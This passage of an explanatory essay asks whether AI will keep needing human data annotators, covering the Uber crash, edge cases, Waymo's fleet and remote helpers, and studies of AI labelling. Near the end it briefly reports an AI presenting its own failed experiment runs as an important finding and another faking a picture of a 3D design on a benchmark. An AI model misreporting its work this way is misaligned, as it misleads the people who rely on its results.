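| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
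| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept predicting that she would stay put or move along with the traffic. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually had the goal of following that lane, while "other" objects had no goal and counted as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of the unknown object. Herzberg was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

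The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a marked crossing. It could still predict from a person's speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber's braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. When avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the safety driver take over. It did not alert the driver during that second. If it then calculated that its permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

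Even without the delay, Uber's limits on braking left little chance of stopping in time. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, and the collision was 1.2 seconds away. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing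 a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two. The NTSB also pointed to Arizona's weak oversight and to Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

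### Did missing labels cause the death?

Dzieza writes that the car "didn't know what to make of someone walking a bike across the street", which fairly describes the changing classifications. The NTSB does not describe Uber's training data, so it is unclear how many labelled examples of people pushing bicycles it contained. More examples might have helped, because if the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

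But the software could have avoided her without knowing what she was. Its sensors had detected something more than five seconds before impact, and a record of the object's positions would have shown it moving towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions when the classification changes, which required programming rather than annotation.

People crossing away from marked crossings weren't rare in Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. Uber knew that people crossed this way, but its software couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. Uber added that goal after the crash.

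Uber also replayed the sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that this version included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

Missing labels may have contributed to Herzberg's death, but even with the same training data, she would probably have survived if the safety driver had been watching the road or the Volvo's own emergency braking had been on.

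## The argument from edge cases, and whether rare cases run out

Dzieza argued in 2023 that edge cases keep annotation from ever being finished, and that the more widely people use AI, the more people it will take to sort out its failures. This was a reply to the many engineers who regard annotation as temporary. As Dzieza describes their view, a developer buys labels as cheaply as possible, trains a model and, if the model works, no longer needs the annotators.

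In Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), an interview from the same month, Dzieza added that automating one kind of annotation can create demand for a more complicated kind. Programs no longer need help to recognise cats and dogs, but the same technology made self-driving cars possible, and those need far more detailed labels. Dzieza said the workforce could grow but did not forecast that it would.

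The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri had already made a related argument in *Ghost Work* (2019), a book based on five years of research among online task workers in India and the United States. They call it the "paradox of automation's last mile", where the last mile is the gap between human abilities and those of computers. People work in that gap until the software has learned the task, and then engineers give them something harder. The gap may never close, because people keep thinking of new uses for AI. Social networks, for example, needed moderators only once the web had become popular, and their automatic filters couldn't keep up.

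The sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli studied carmakers' use of small online tasks in *Micro-work, artificial intelligence and the automotive industry* (2019). They conclude that the need for this work is structural and will continue as the industry develops. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), Tubaro, Casilli and Coville take up Gray and Suri's paradox and ask which tasks are temporary and which will last. Casilli was still arguing in 2025 that data work is not temporary, according to WageIndicator's *The myth of automation*.

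These writers combine two sources of work, the cases an existing system can't handle and the new things people want AI to do. Only the first concerns edge cases. If cars could one day drive themselves on any road, annotators would have no more driving edge cases to label, but Gray and Suri would expect engineers to be working on some other machine by then.

### Four premises and three conclusions

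The argument from edge cases has four premises:

1. Models fail on cases unlike their training data.
2. The world keeps producing such cases, and models in wider use meet more of them.
3. Only people can settle these cases.
4. Settling them takes enough paid work to make up for the work that AI takes over.

People draw three conclusions from the argument from edge cases. The most modest is that AI developers will always need some annotators. This follows from the first three premises, but a single annotator would make it true. A stronger conclusion is that the total amount of work won't fall, which also requires the fourth premise. The strongest is that today's annotators will keep their jobs, which doesn't follow even if all four premises are true.

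Suppose 1,000 people in Nairobi spend 40,000 hours a week outlining vehicles. A model takes over the outlining, and the developer starts buying 40,000 hours a week from nurses in Texas, who grade medical answers. The total hours are the same, but all 1,000 labellers in Nairobi have lost their jobs.

According to the subtitle of Dzieza's article, a "vast tasker underclass" is "not going anywhere". That may be true of the workforce as a whole, but the article also describes how tasks left Kenya for other countries. Gray's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), a post on the Social Media Collective research blog, describes workers whom automation continually displaces, and markets for new kinds of task that appear and vanish quickly. Proponents of the argument therefore mostly defend the two weaker conclusions, and their own evidence counts against the strongest.

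### Do newer models still fail on unfamiliar cases?

When a model is trained on very broad data, fewer cases are unfamiliar to it. An early example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web, so OpenAI didn't have to pay annotators to label them. CLIP classified 76% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, about as many as a standard network trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet pictures. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network got 25%.

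CLIP recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple program trained on labelled digits. CLIP's training data had contained almost nothing that looked like them. Meta's newer SAM 3 also needed a lot of human correction on pictures of food and drink, which the team had not trained it on.

Self-driving cars show a similar mixture of progress and failure. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that Waymo started fully driverless operation in four more metropolitan areas within about a month. Franklin Trujillo, who leads the company's expansion team, said that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. If so, expanding to a new city no longer always requires new labels.

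Waymo also wants its cars to handle edge cases they have never seen, but they don't do so reliably. In May 2026 one of its cars drove into a motorway lane closed for construction, swerved through the traffic cones and accelerated past workers while police shouted at it to stop. The passenger pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the motorway. Waymo later recalled the software and suspended motorway rides while it worked on a fix.

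Koopman told the newspaper that the technology struggles to detect when a situation is new, and is then prone to overconfidence. A car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help. Waymo points out that its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A system can be much safer than people on average and still fail strangely in situations that most people would handle.

The first premise therefore still holds, though broad training has reduced the number of cases it applies to. But not every failure requires more labels, as the Uber crash showed, and some failures involve events that are hardly rare. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Berkeley, said that crowds at a marathon or festival are part of a normal weekend in a big city.

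### How quickly new kinds of case turn up

The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate how much of the unfamiliar is still to come:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / items seen

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has recorded 10,000 unusual situations, which engineers have sorted into 600 kinds. They have seen 300 of these kinds only once, including a horse on a motorway slip road. The chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind is about 300 / 10,000, or 3%.

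The reason is that 300 of the 10,000 recorded situations were the only one of their kind. Each of those 300 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999, so 3% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next situation will be new.

This chance usually falls as the records grow, and how fast depends on how quickly new kinds accumulate. In one simple model, the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of items:

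kinds seen = *c* × √*n*

Here *n* is the number of items and *c* is a constant, which is 6 in the example because 6 × √10,000 = 600. The chance that the next item is new is *c* / (2√*n*), which again gives 3%. After a million situations, the engineers would have seen 6,000 kinds, and the chance would have fallen to 0.3%. Rare cases never run out in this model, but each new one takes longer to find.

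The number of new kinds per day is that chance multiplied by the number of items per day, so it depends on how fast use grows. The table starts with 10,000 situations in the first year and shows how many new kinds turn up each year.

| Year | Use stays the same | Use grows by 20,000 situations a year | Use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 249 | 600 | 439 |
| 3 | 191 | 600 | 548 |
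| 4 | 161 | 600 | 736 |
| 5 | 142 | 600 | 1,017 |

If the cars are driven the same amount each year, the number of new kinds of unusual situation they meet annually falls by three quarters in five years. Use has to keep growing to hold that number steady. If use doubles every year, the number dips and then rises. The cars meet 160,000 unusual situations in the fifth year, but only 0.6% of them are new, compared with 6% in the first. The annual number of new kinds can therefore rise even as each car finds fewer of them.

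The square root is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If the number of kinds grew as experience to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in experience would cut the chance of encountering a new kind by 37%, not 90%. If the number of kinds were finite, new ones would eventually stop appearing.

The calculation also assumes that the world doesn't change, but manufacturers launch new vehicles and cities redesign their junctions. This makes the argument from edge cases stronger than it appears from the table. If the cars met 100 kinds a year that hadn't existed before, the first column could never fall much below 100, however long the cars had been driving.

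On the other hand, a model may be able to handle a new kind of case without new labels. A person in a dinosaur costume may be new to a self-driving car, but the car only has to recognise a pedestrian. The better a model generalises in this way, the fewer new kinds of case people have to label.

### Waymo's growing fleet

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has been growing faster than any column in the table, from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by August 2026. It aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

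By February 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver and was adding about four million a week. If Waymo meets its targets and each car keeps driving as far as before, the total will reach about 1.4 billion miles by the end of 2027. The fleet would then have nearly seven times as many cars as in February 2026 and, under the square-root model, would meet about two and a half times as many new kinds of situation per week. If the fleet then stopped growing, the number of new kinds it met per week would fall by about 30% within a year.

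A larger fleet also encounters known rare events more often. Koopman says in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* that events once rare enough to ignore start to matter at about a hundred cars. If an event happens once every ten million miles, a hundred cars driving as far as Waymo's did in February would encounter it about once every 75 weeks, and 3,000 would encounter it every two and a half weeks. But because it is the same event each time, it creates new annotation work only until the cars can handle it.

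Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, said the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded, while the New York Times reported that edge cases appeared to be piling up. Both could be true if Karp meant the rate per mile. Waymo issued three recalls for software problems between December 2025 and August 2026, after three in the previous 22 months. The monthly rate was about two and a half times as high, but the fleet grew by much more than that. Six recalls are too few to establish a trend, and their number also depends on how strict regulators are.

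The second premise therefore holds for Waymo at present, mostly because its fleet is growing. It would be much weaker for a company whose fleet had stopped growing.

### Helping a car is not the same as labelling data

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a human remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, or one hour of agent time for every 340 miles driven. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week.

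About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. Waymo's letter to Senator Ed Markey (2026) describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds, and the car can reject the advice. Most of the time, the car resolves the problem itself before the agent replies. Agents don't steer, although Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

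Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars' requests for remote help per mile had fallen considerably, but it withheld the number of requests, so outsiders can't check how much help the cars need. Markey had written to seven companies and accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

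This work resembles annotation, since a person looks at a picture that confuses a model and says what it shows. But a label in a training set can improve every car that later uses the model, while an agent's answer helps one car once. Suppose 500 cars get stuck behind parked lorries. Agents must answer 500 questions, and another 500 if it happens again next month. Annotators might label a few hundred such scenes, after which the cars can drive around parked lorries without help.

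Demand for agents therefore depends on how far the cars drive and how often they request help, while demand for labels depends more on how many new problems arise. With 20,000 cars and the same ratio of agents to cars as in February, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. To need only 70, it would have to cut requests per mile by about 85%.

Gray and Suri include both kinds of work in their argument. In one example, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, the software can't match his selfie to the photo on file, and a worker in Hyderabad has to confirm quickly that it is the same man. They estimate that such checks happened about 13,000 times a day in the United States. Drivers will keep changing their appearance, so this work will continue for as long as the software can't handle such cases alone, even though the cases aren't new. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* divides such work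 into preparing an AI system, checking its output and doing work that customers believe the AI does. Annotating training data is part of preparation, and it can shrink while the other two grow.

The jobs also differ. Waymo's agents need a driving licence and a clean driving record, and they work in shifts because a car may need help at any hour. Annotators can label footage a week after it was recorded, so a vendor can wait for the cheapest available person. An annotator who loses work outlining cars therefore can't count on being hired as an agent.

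Live help can become annotation if a developer uses the agents' answers as training data. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, records its remote sessions and reviews them to improve the product. That makes the agents' work more useful, but may also reduce the need to pay others to label the same scenes.

### Simulating events before they happen

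Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. In February 2026, Waymo presented a system that generates driving scenes, including the camera images and lidar data that a car would receive (*The Waymo World Model*, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, the system can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a lion or a tumbleweed the size of a car.

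Engineers can describe a scene in words, put other vehicles where they want them, or replay a real drive with the car making a different decision. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up. Waymo's software has driven billions of miles in simulation, many times its distance on real roads.

Simulation weakens the link between rare events and paid labelling. A real fleet might need years to film a thousand elephants from different angles, and annotators would then have to outline them. In a simulation, engineers can generate as many elephants as they need. If they choose where each one stands, they already know the correct label and don't need an annotator. They may still need people to check whether the scenes are realistic, particularly if a model generated them from a short description.

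But engineers can only order an event they have thought of or found in somebody's video. During San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked junctions, some ran out of battery in the traffic, and tow trucks couldn't get through to them. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks. Waymo had prepared for the evening and sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, but didn't prevent this combination of problems.

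An event can remain a problem even after engineers have thought of it. The scenes Waymo showed in February included a flooded street with floating furniture. Six months later, Koopman named floods among the problems that robotaxi companies had not been able to fix.

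## Whether AI can label the hard cases itself

The argument that edge cases will keep human labellers employed assumes that only people can settle them. For ordinary items, that assumption was already doubtful in 2023. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from that year in which ChatGPT labelled several kinds of text more accurately than online workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But a high average can hide poor accuracy on edge cases. If one item in 20 is hard, a model that gets 98% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right still averages 95%.

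Developers have four main ways to avoid paying for a human label. A model can label items by following written guidelines. A model can also rate answers against written principles. A program can check the answers. Or a model can label the easy items and leave the uncertain ones to people.

### Labelling from written guidelines

The simplest way to replace an annotator is to give a model a prompt with the guidelines, one item and a request for a label. A program repeats this for every item. If an engineer changes a rule, the model can relabel everything overnight.

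Hakimi and colleagues compared this method with human labelling on comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants, which is easily confused with criticism of immigration policy. From 278,000 comments, a model picked out 25,974 that mentioned immigration, and six annotators labelled 5,000 of those. The researchers set aside 1,200 comments that several people had labelled for testing, and used the other 3,800 for training. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28.

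Everyone answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In a pilot with a single question, annotators had barely agreed (a kappa of 0.175). GPT-5.2 also did worse with one question. It labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, compared with 34% with two questions, almost exactly the human figure.

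The team then used the labels to train four small language models to detect hostile comments. The models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the comments in a category and rarely puts others there by mistake. The table shows their F1 scores on the test, averaged across the two categories (hostile and other) and ten training runs.

| Small model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
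|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, human and AI labels worked about equally well for three of the four models. The AI labels did better overall mainly because they cost a tenth of a cent each instead of eight cents, so the researchers could afford many more of them. Even with that advantage, german-bert did better with the human labels. The $28 also excludes the human test labels needed to measure how good the AI labels were, which cost at least another $100.

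These scores are averages, and the results were quite different on the hardest topic, border control. The share of border control comments labelled hostile was 49 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the annotators, and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5, an open model the team also tested. These gaps hardly affected the overall scores, so a developer who checked only those would have missed them.

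### Rating answers against written principles

Preference comparisons have no single correct label, but a model can still make them if someone writes down what to prefer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It has two stages:

1. A chatbot answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the rewritten answers.
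2. The fine-tuned chatbot writes two answers to a request, and a model estimates the probability that each one fits a principle better. These estimates take the place of human choices in training the reward model.

The team used 16 principles about harmlessness. In the second stage, a model made about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, so annotators no longer had to compare harmful answers. People still wrote the principles and supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, the chatbot's other goal.

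Developers have since extended the method. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its rules. The company said that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Developers also apply the same idea to single tasks by having a model grade answers against a rubric.

Written principles work best when they clearly favour one answer. "Choose the less harmful answer" rules out instructions for building a bomb, but it doesn't settle how much to tell an anxious patient about a drug's side effects. A model labelling by that principle will choose an answer anyway, and it may apply the same odd reading to thousands of comparisons. Human annotators would have disagreed with each other, which would have shown that the principle was unclear.

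### Checking answers with a program

A program can test some answers, so they need no judge. For example, a model may have to write code that finds the median of a list of numbers. The test program runs the code on 3, 1, 2 and checks that the result is 2, then runs it on 4, 1, 3, 2 and checks that the result is 2.5. The model gets a reward only if every result is right, and developers can train it on millions of such tasks without an annotator reading any of its code.

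Tests that grade code automatically can miss edge cases. If no test uses an empty list, code that crashes on one still gets full marks. Someone has to think of that case, though that person may be a programmer rather than a labeller, and a model can also suggest tests.

Formal proofs get a stricter check. A program verifies that each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean follows from the rules of logic. The proof has to cover every case, including unusual ones. But the program can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives. Someone who overlooks this may write a valid proof of the wrong claim.

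Automatic checks therefore replace human labels most fully when the question is precise. They are little help in deciding whether a comment is hostile or a wicker bowl full of apples is decorative.

### Sending the uncertain items to people

The fourth method is to try to identify in advance which items a model will get wrong. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones. A model is right on 98% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, while people are right on 98% and 90%. An AI label costs 0.1 cents and a human label 8.3 cents, as in the TikTok study.

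| Who labels | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on hard items | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 94.2% | 60% | $10 |
| People only | 97.2% | 90% | $830 |
| Model, with people relabelling all 1,000 hard items | 97.2% | 90% | $93 |
| Model, with people relabelling 700 hard and 300 easy items | 96.3% | 81% | $93 |

If the system identifies the hard items perfectly, it matches human accuracy at about a ninth of the cost. In the last row, which is more realistic, the model assigns high confidence to 300 hard items, so nobody checks them, and it mislabels 120. Overall accuracy falls by about one percentage point, but accuracy on the hard items falls by nine.

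Sending an item to a person is worthwhile if

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of a human label

Using a person cuts the chance of error on these hard items by 30 percentage points, so human labelling is worth paying for only if an error would cost the buyer more than about 28 cents. That is certainly true of a mislabelled tumour but may not be true of a mislabelled shirt.

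A second model can estimate how likely each of the system's labels is to be wrong. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets of pictures, short texts and questions about medical images, then sent the labels judged most likely to be wrong to people. On most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. A different model was usually better than GPT-4o at finding GPT-4o's mistakes. These results are averages, and the experiment treated every human correction as right.

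Another method is to have two models label everything and send people the items the models disagree on. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) did this with French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, whose faded pages list doctors' names, addresses and opening hours. Two models read each column, and a person settled their disagreements. A second pair of models and another person did the same, and a final reviewer compared the two results. Each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of the 13,595 entries in the finished dataset.

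That figure excludes much of the difficult material. Yi had first removed 150 of the 210 columns, including those on which the models disagreed too often. With all the columns included, the pairs agreed on 75% and 80% of entries. Yi also had a person check 60 entries that the models had agreed on, who found no mistakes. This is encouraging, but with so small a sample, the result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

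### Testing models on the hard items

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for hard cases separately. The study used transcripts of online maths lessons, in which each remark by a tutor needed one of 30 labels, including "none", for what the tutor was doing. Two education experts drafted the guidelines, then spent six months labelling remarks, discussing disagreements and revising them.

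The researchers gave the first version to six models from different companies, which labelled 6,595 new remarks. They measured disagreement about each remark with the formula

disagreement = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ 6

where *p* is the share of the six models that chose a given label. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. A three-three split gives 0.39, and three labels with two votes each give 0.61.

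Each expert then labelled 60 remarks on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers, and explained every choice. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the 120 labels and explanations to rewrite the guidelines. The six models then labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version of the guidelines, and He and colleagues compared the models' combined answers with labels the experts had agreed on. The last two columns show F1 scores for the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement between models and the ten that had caused the least.

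| Version of the guidelines | Accuracy on all remarks | F1, most disputed labels | F1, least disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' first version | 53.4% | 0.295 | 0.660 |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0.674 |
| Experts' version after six months | 57.8% | 0.429 | 0.667 |
| Revised by a model using the experts' 120 labels | 64.9% | 0.568 | 0.727 |

The score on the most disputed labels nearly doubled when experts helped the model revise, but the model's revision made almost no difference without them. People were therefore necessary for the hard cases, but two experts spent less than six hours in total on the 120 labels.

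Those hours don't replace the six months of work, because the experts already knew the material when they labelled the 120 remarks. Each estimated that they had spent about 300 hours on the wider project. Their own judgements also served as the answer key. The test involved only two experts and one project, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. Even with the best guidelines, the models were wrong on more than a third of remarks.

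In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested models on Bangla, a language with less training data. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, and three graduate students voted on whether each was harmless or belonged to one of five kinds of harmful content. The researchers then gave 17 models the same task, and none met their standard for a human-like annotator. They had set that standard with the help of 55 people who labelled 100 of the comments.

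The models' labels also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. The prompt told each model to label as someone with a particular identity. Changing that identity from "journalist" to "not journalist" changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels for 31% of comments. For Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, switching between "female" and "not female" changed fewer than 1% of labels.

Hasan and colleagues chose a hard subject, but they report averages and don't separate easy comments from hard ones. Some of the difficulty came from overlapping categories, since the models did better when the researchers removed a few, especially "offensive". The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. All were old by the time the study appeared in February 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do in Bangla.

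### Shared blind spots and misplaced confidence

Comparing two models' answers doesn't catch a mistake that both models make. Yi's models were wrong on about 8.7% and 4.4% of entries. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.087 × 0.044, or 0.4%, of entries, and they would give the same wrong answer even less often. But if a third of the second model's errors matched the first's, about 1.5% of entries would contain undetected mistakes, nearly four times as many.

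Yi found such a mistake in the directories. Three of the four models read the printed name "Taibout" as "Taitbout", and the fourth read it as "Taihout". Yi blames a hyphen at a line break that looked like a faded letter. Paris also has a rue Taitbout, so the models may have filled in a name from their training data. One pair of models gave the same wrong spelling, so nobody checked it. The other pair gave two different wrong spellings, and the human reviewer chose "Taitbout". The two results then matched, so the mistake passed the final comparison.

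Models from different companies learn from much the same web text, so they are likely to share some misunderstandings. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the TikTok study, where GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both labelled far too many border-control comments as hostile. Human annotators also share misunderstandings, such as those of American slang in the Reddit emotion labels. People and models probably misunderstand different things, so combining them may catch more mistakes than using either alone.

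A model can also be confident and wrong. Hakimi and colleagues measured the share of their small models' mistakes that came with a confidence above 90%. It was 2% to 14% for models trained on human labels. For those trained on the larger sets of AI labels, it was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5. A moderation team that rechecked every decision below 90% confidence would catch at least 86 of every 100 mistakes made by a model trained on human labels, but might catch only 61 if the labels came from Qwen3.5.

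Asking a model to explain its label doesn't solve this. In the Bangla study, most models' reasons closely resembled the human annotators', even when the models labelled poorly. The researchers admit that their similarity measures give high scores too easily, but a reviewer who accepts a label because the explanation sounds sensible will still miss mistakes.

### Who checks the checker

A model's labels can influence the people who review them. Yi summarises a 2025 experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara in which annotators who saw a model's suggestion tended to adopt it. They felt more confident than annotators who worked without suggestions, but were no faster. A buyer who pays for human review may therefore get labels close to the model's originals.

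The tutoring study offers indirect support. In another version of the experiment, the same experts reviewed and edited guidelines that a model had drafted, instead of labelling remarks themselves. They took less than an hour each, but accuracy was 53.7% at best, hardly better than with the model's unedited draft. The task was shorter and covered different labels, so deference to the model may not explain the small gain. But the experts contributed much more when they had to decide for themselves before seeing a model's proposal.

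Hiding the model's answer from the reviewer prevents this influence, but it also removes most of the time saved. Hiding it for only a random sample takes less work. If people label 300 randomly chosen items from scratch and find that the model labelled them all correctly, its error rate across the dataset is probably below 1%, whether the dataset has 10,000 items or ten million. But a random sample of 300 will contain only about three items of a kind that makes up 1% of the data, so someone has to search specifically for rare cases to check them.

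A second model can check the work instead, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing charts. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model that can't do a job to that standard may also fail to notice when another model's work falls short.

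*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own results in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checker that lacked the same understanding would have accepted the conclusion.

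A checker cannot find some mistakes just by reading the answer. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that in one project GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D design, which a checker could discover only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting its geometry. A better checker might inspect the file, but someone would first have to test whether it does.

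### Annotators who use chatbots

Some labels that buyers believe are human come from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records to detect pasted text and software to recognise machine-written summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small, and the share may be lower for tasks such as drawing boxes, because chatbots are especially good at summarising. But chatbots have improved greatly since, and vendors have dismissed professional annotators for using them too.

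The usual quality checks may not reveal that labellers are using chatbots. Test items with known answers catch careless labellers, but a chatbot will often get them right. Monitoring software can record that someone pasted text, but it can't detect that they read an answer on their phone and typed it in.

Annotators' secret use of AI matters most for hard cases, because the buyer was paying for judgement that models couldn't supply. It can also make AI labelling look better than it is. Suppose a model agrees with annotators' own judgements 70% of the time, but 40% of the annotators in a test secretly copy that model's answers. Measured agreement would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100%, or 82%. The developer might then conclude that it no longer needs annotators, even though some of the labels used in the test came from the model itself.

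### Knowing the answer and having the right to decide

Annotators can be necessary because they know something a model doesn't, such as how to recognise a sidewinder (a wildlife biologist) or a Bangla insult (a native speaker). This advantage can disappear as models improve. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

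People can also be necessary because the decision is theirs to make. Knowing more about shirts doesn't reveal whether a company wants its software to count their reflections. He et al. suggest that this is why their model couldn't improve the tutoring guidelines alone. When two labels were both plausible, it couldn't find out which one the experts wanted. A better model might guess more accurately, but the experts' decision would still determine which label was correct.

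The same applies to preferences. A model can learn from past choices that a user likes short answers, and it may predict the next one very well. But if the user wants a long answer this time, the prediction is wrong, however much the model has learned about good writing.

One comment in the TikTok study raises both issues. It said, in German, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an apparently sarcastic emoji and the word "Leitkultur", a term for a national culture to which immigrants are supposed to adapt. The writer might have been mocking either that idea or tolerance. Small models trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all confidently chose the label that most annotators had rejected. Only the writer knows what the comment meant. But a social network still needs a policy for comments that may be hostile, and knowing more German won't determine what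 that policy should be.

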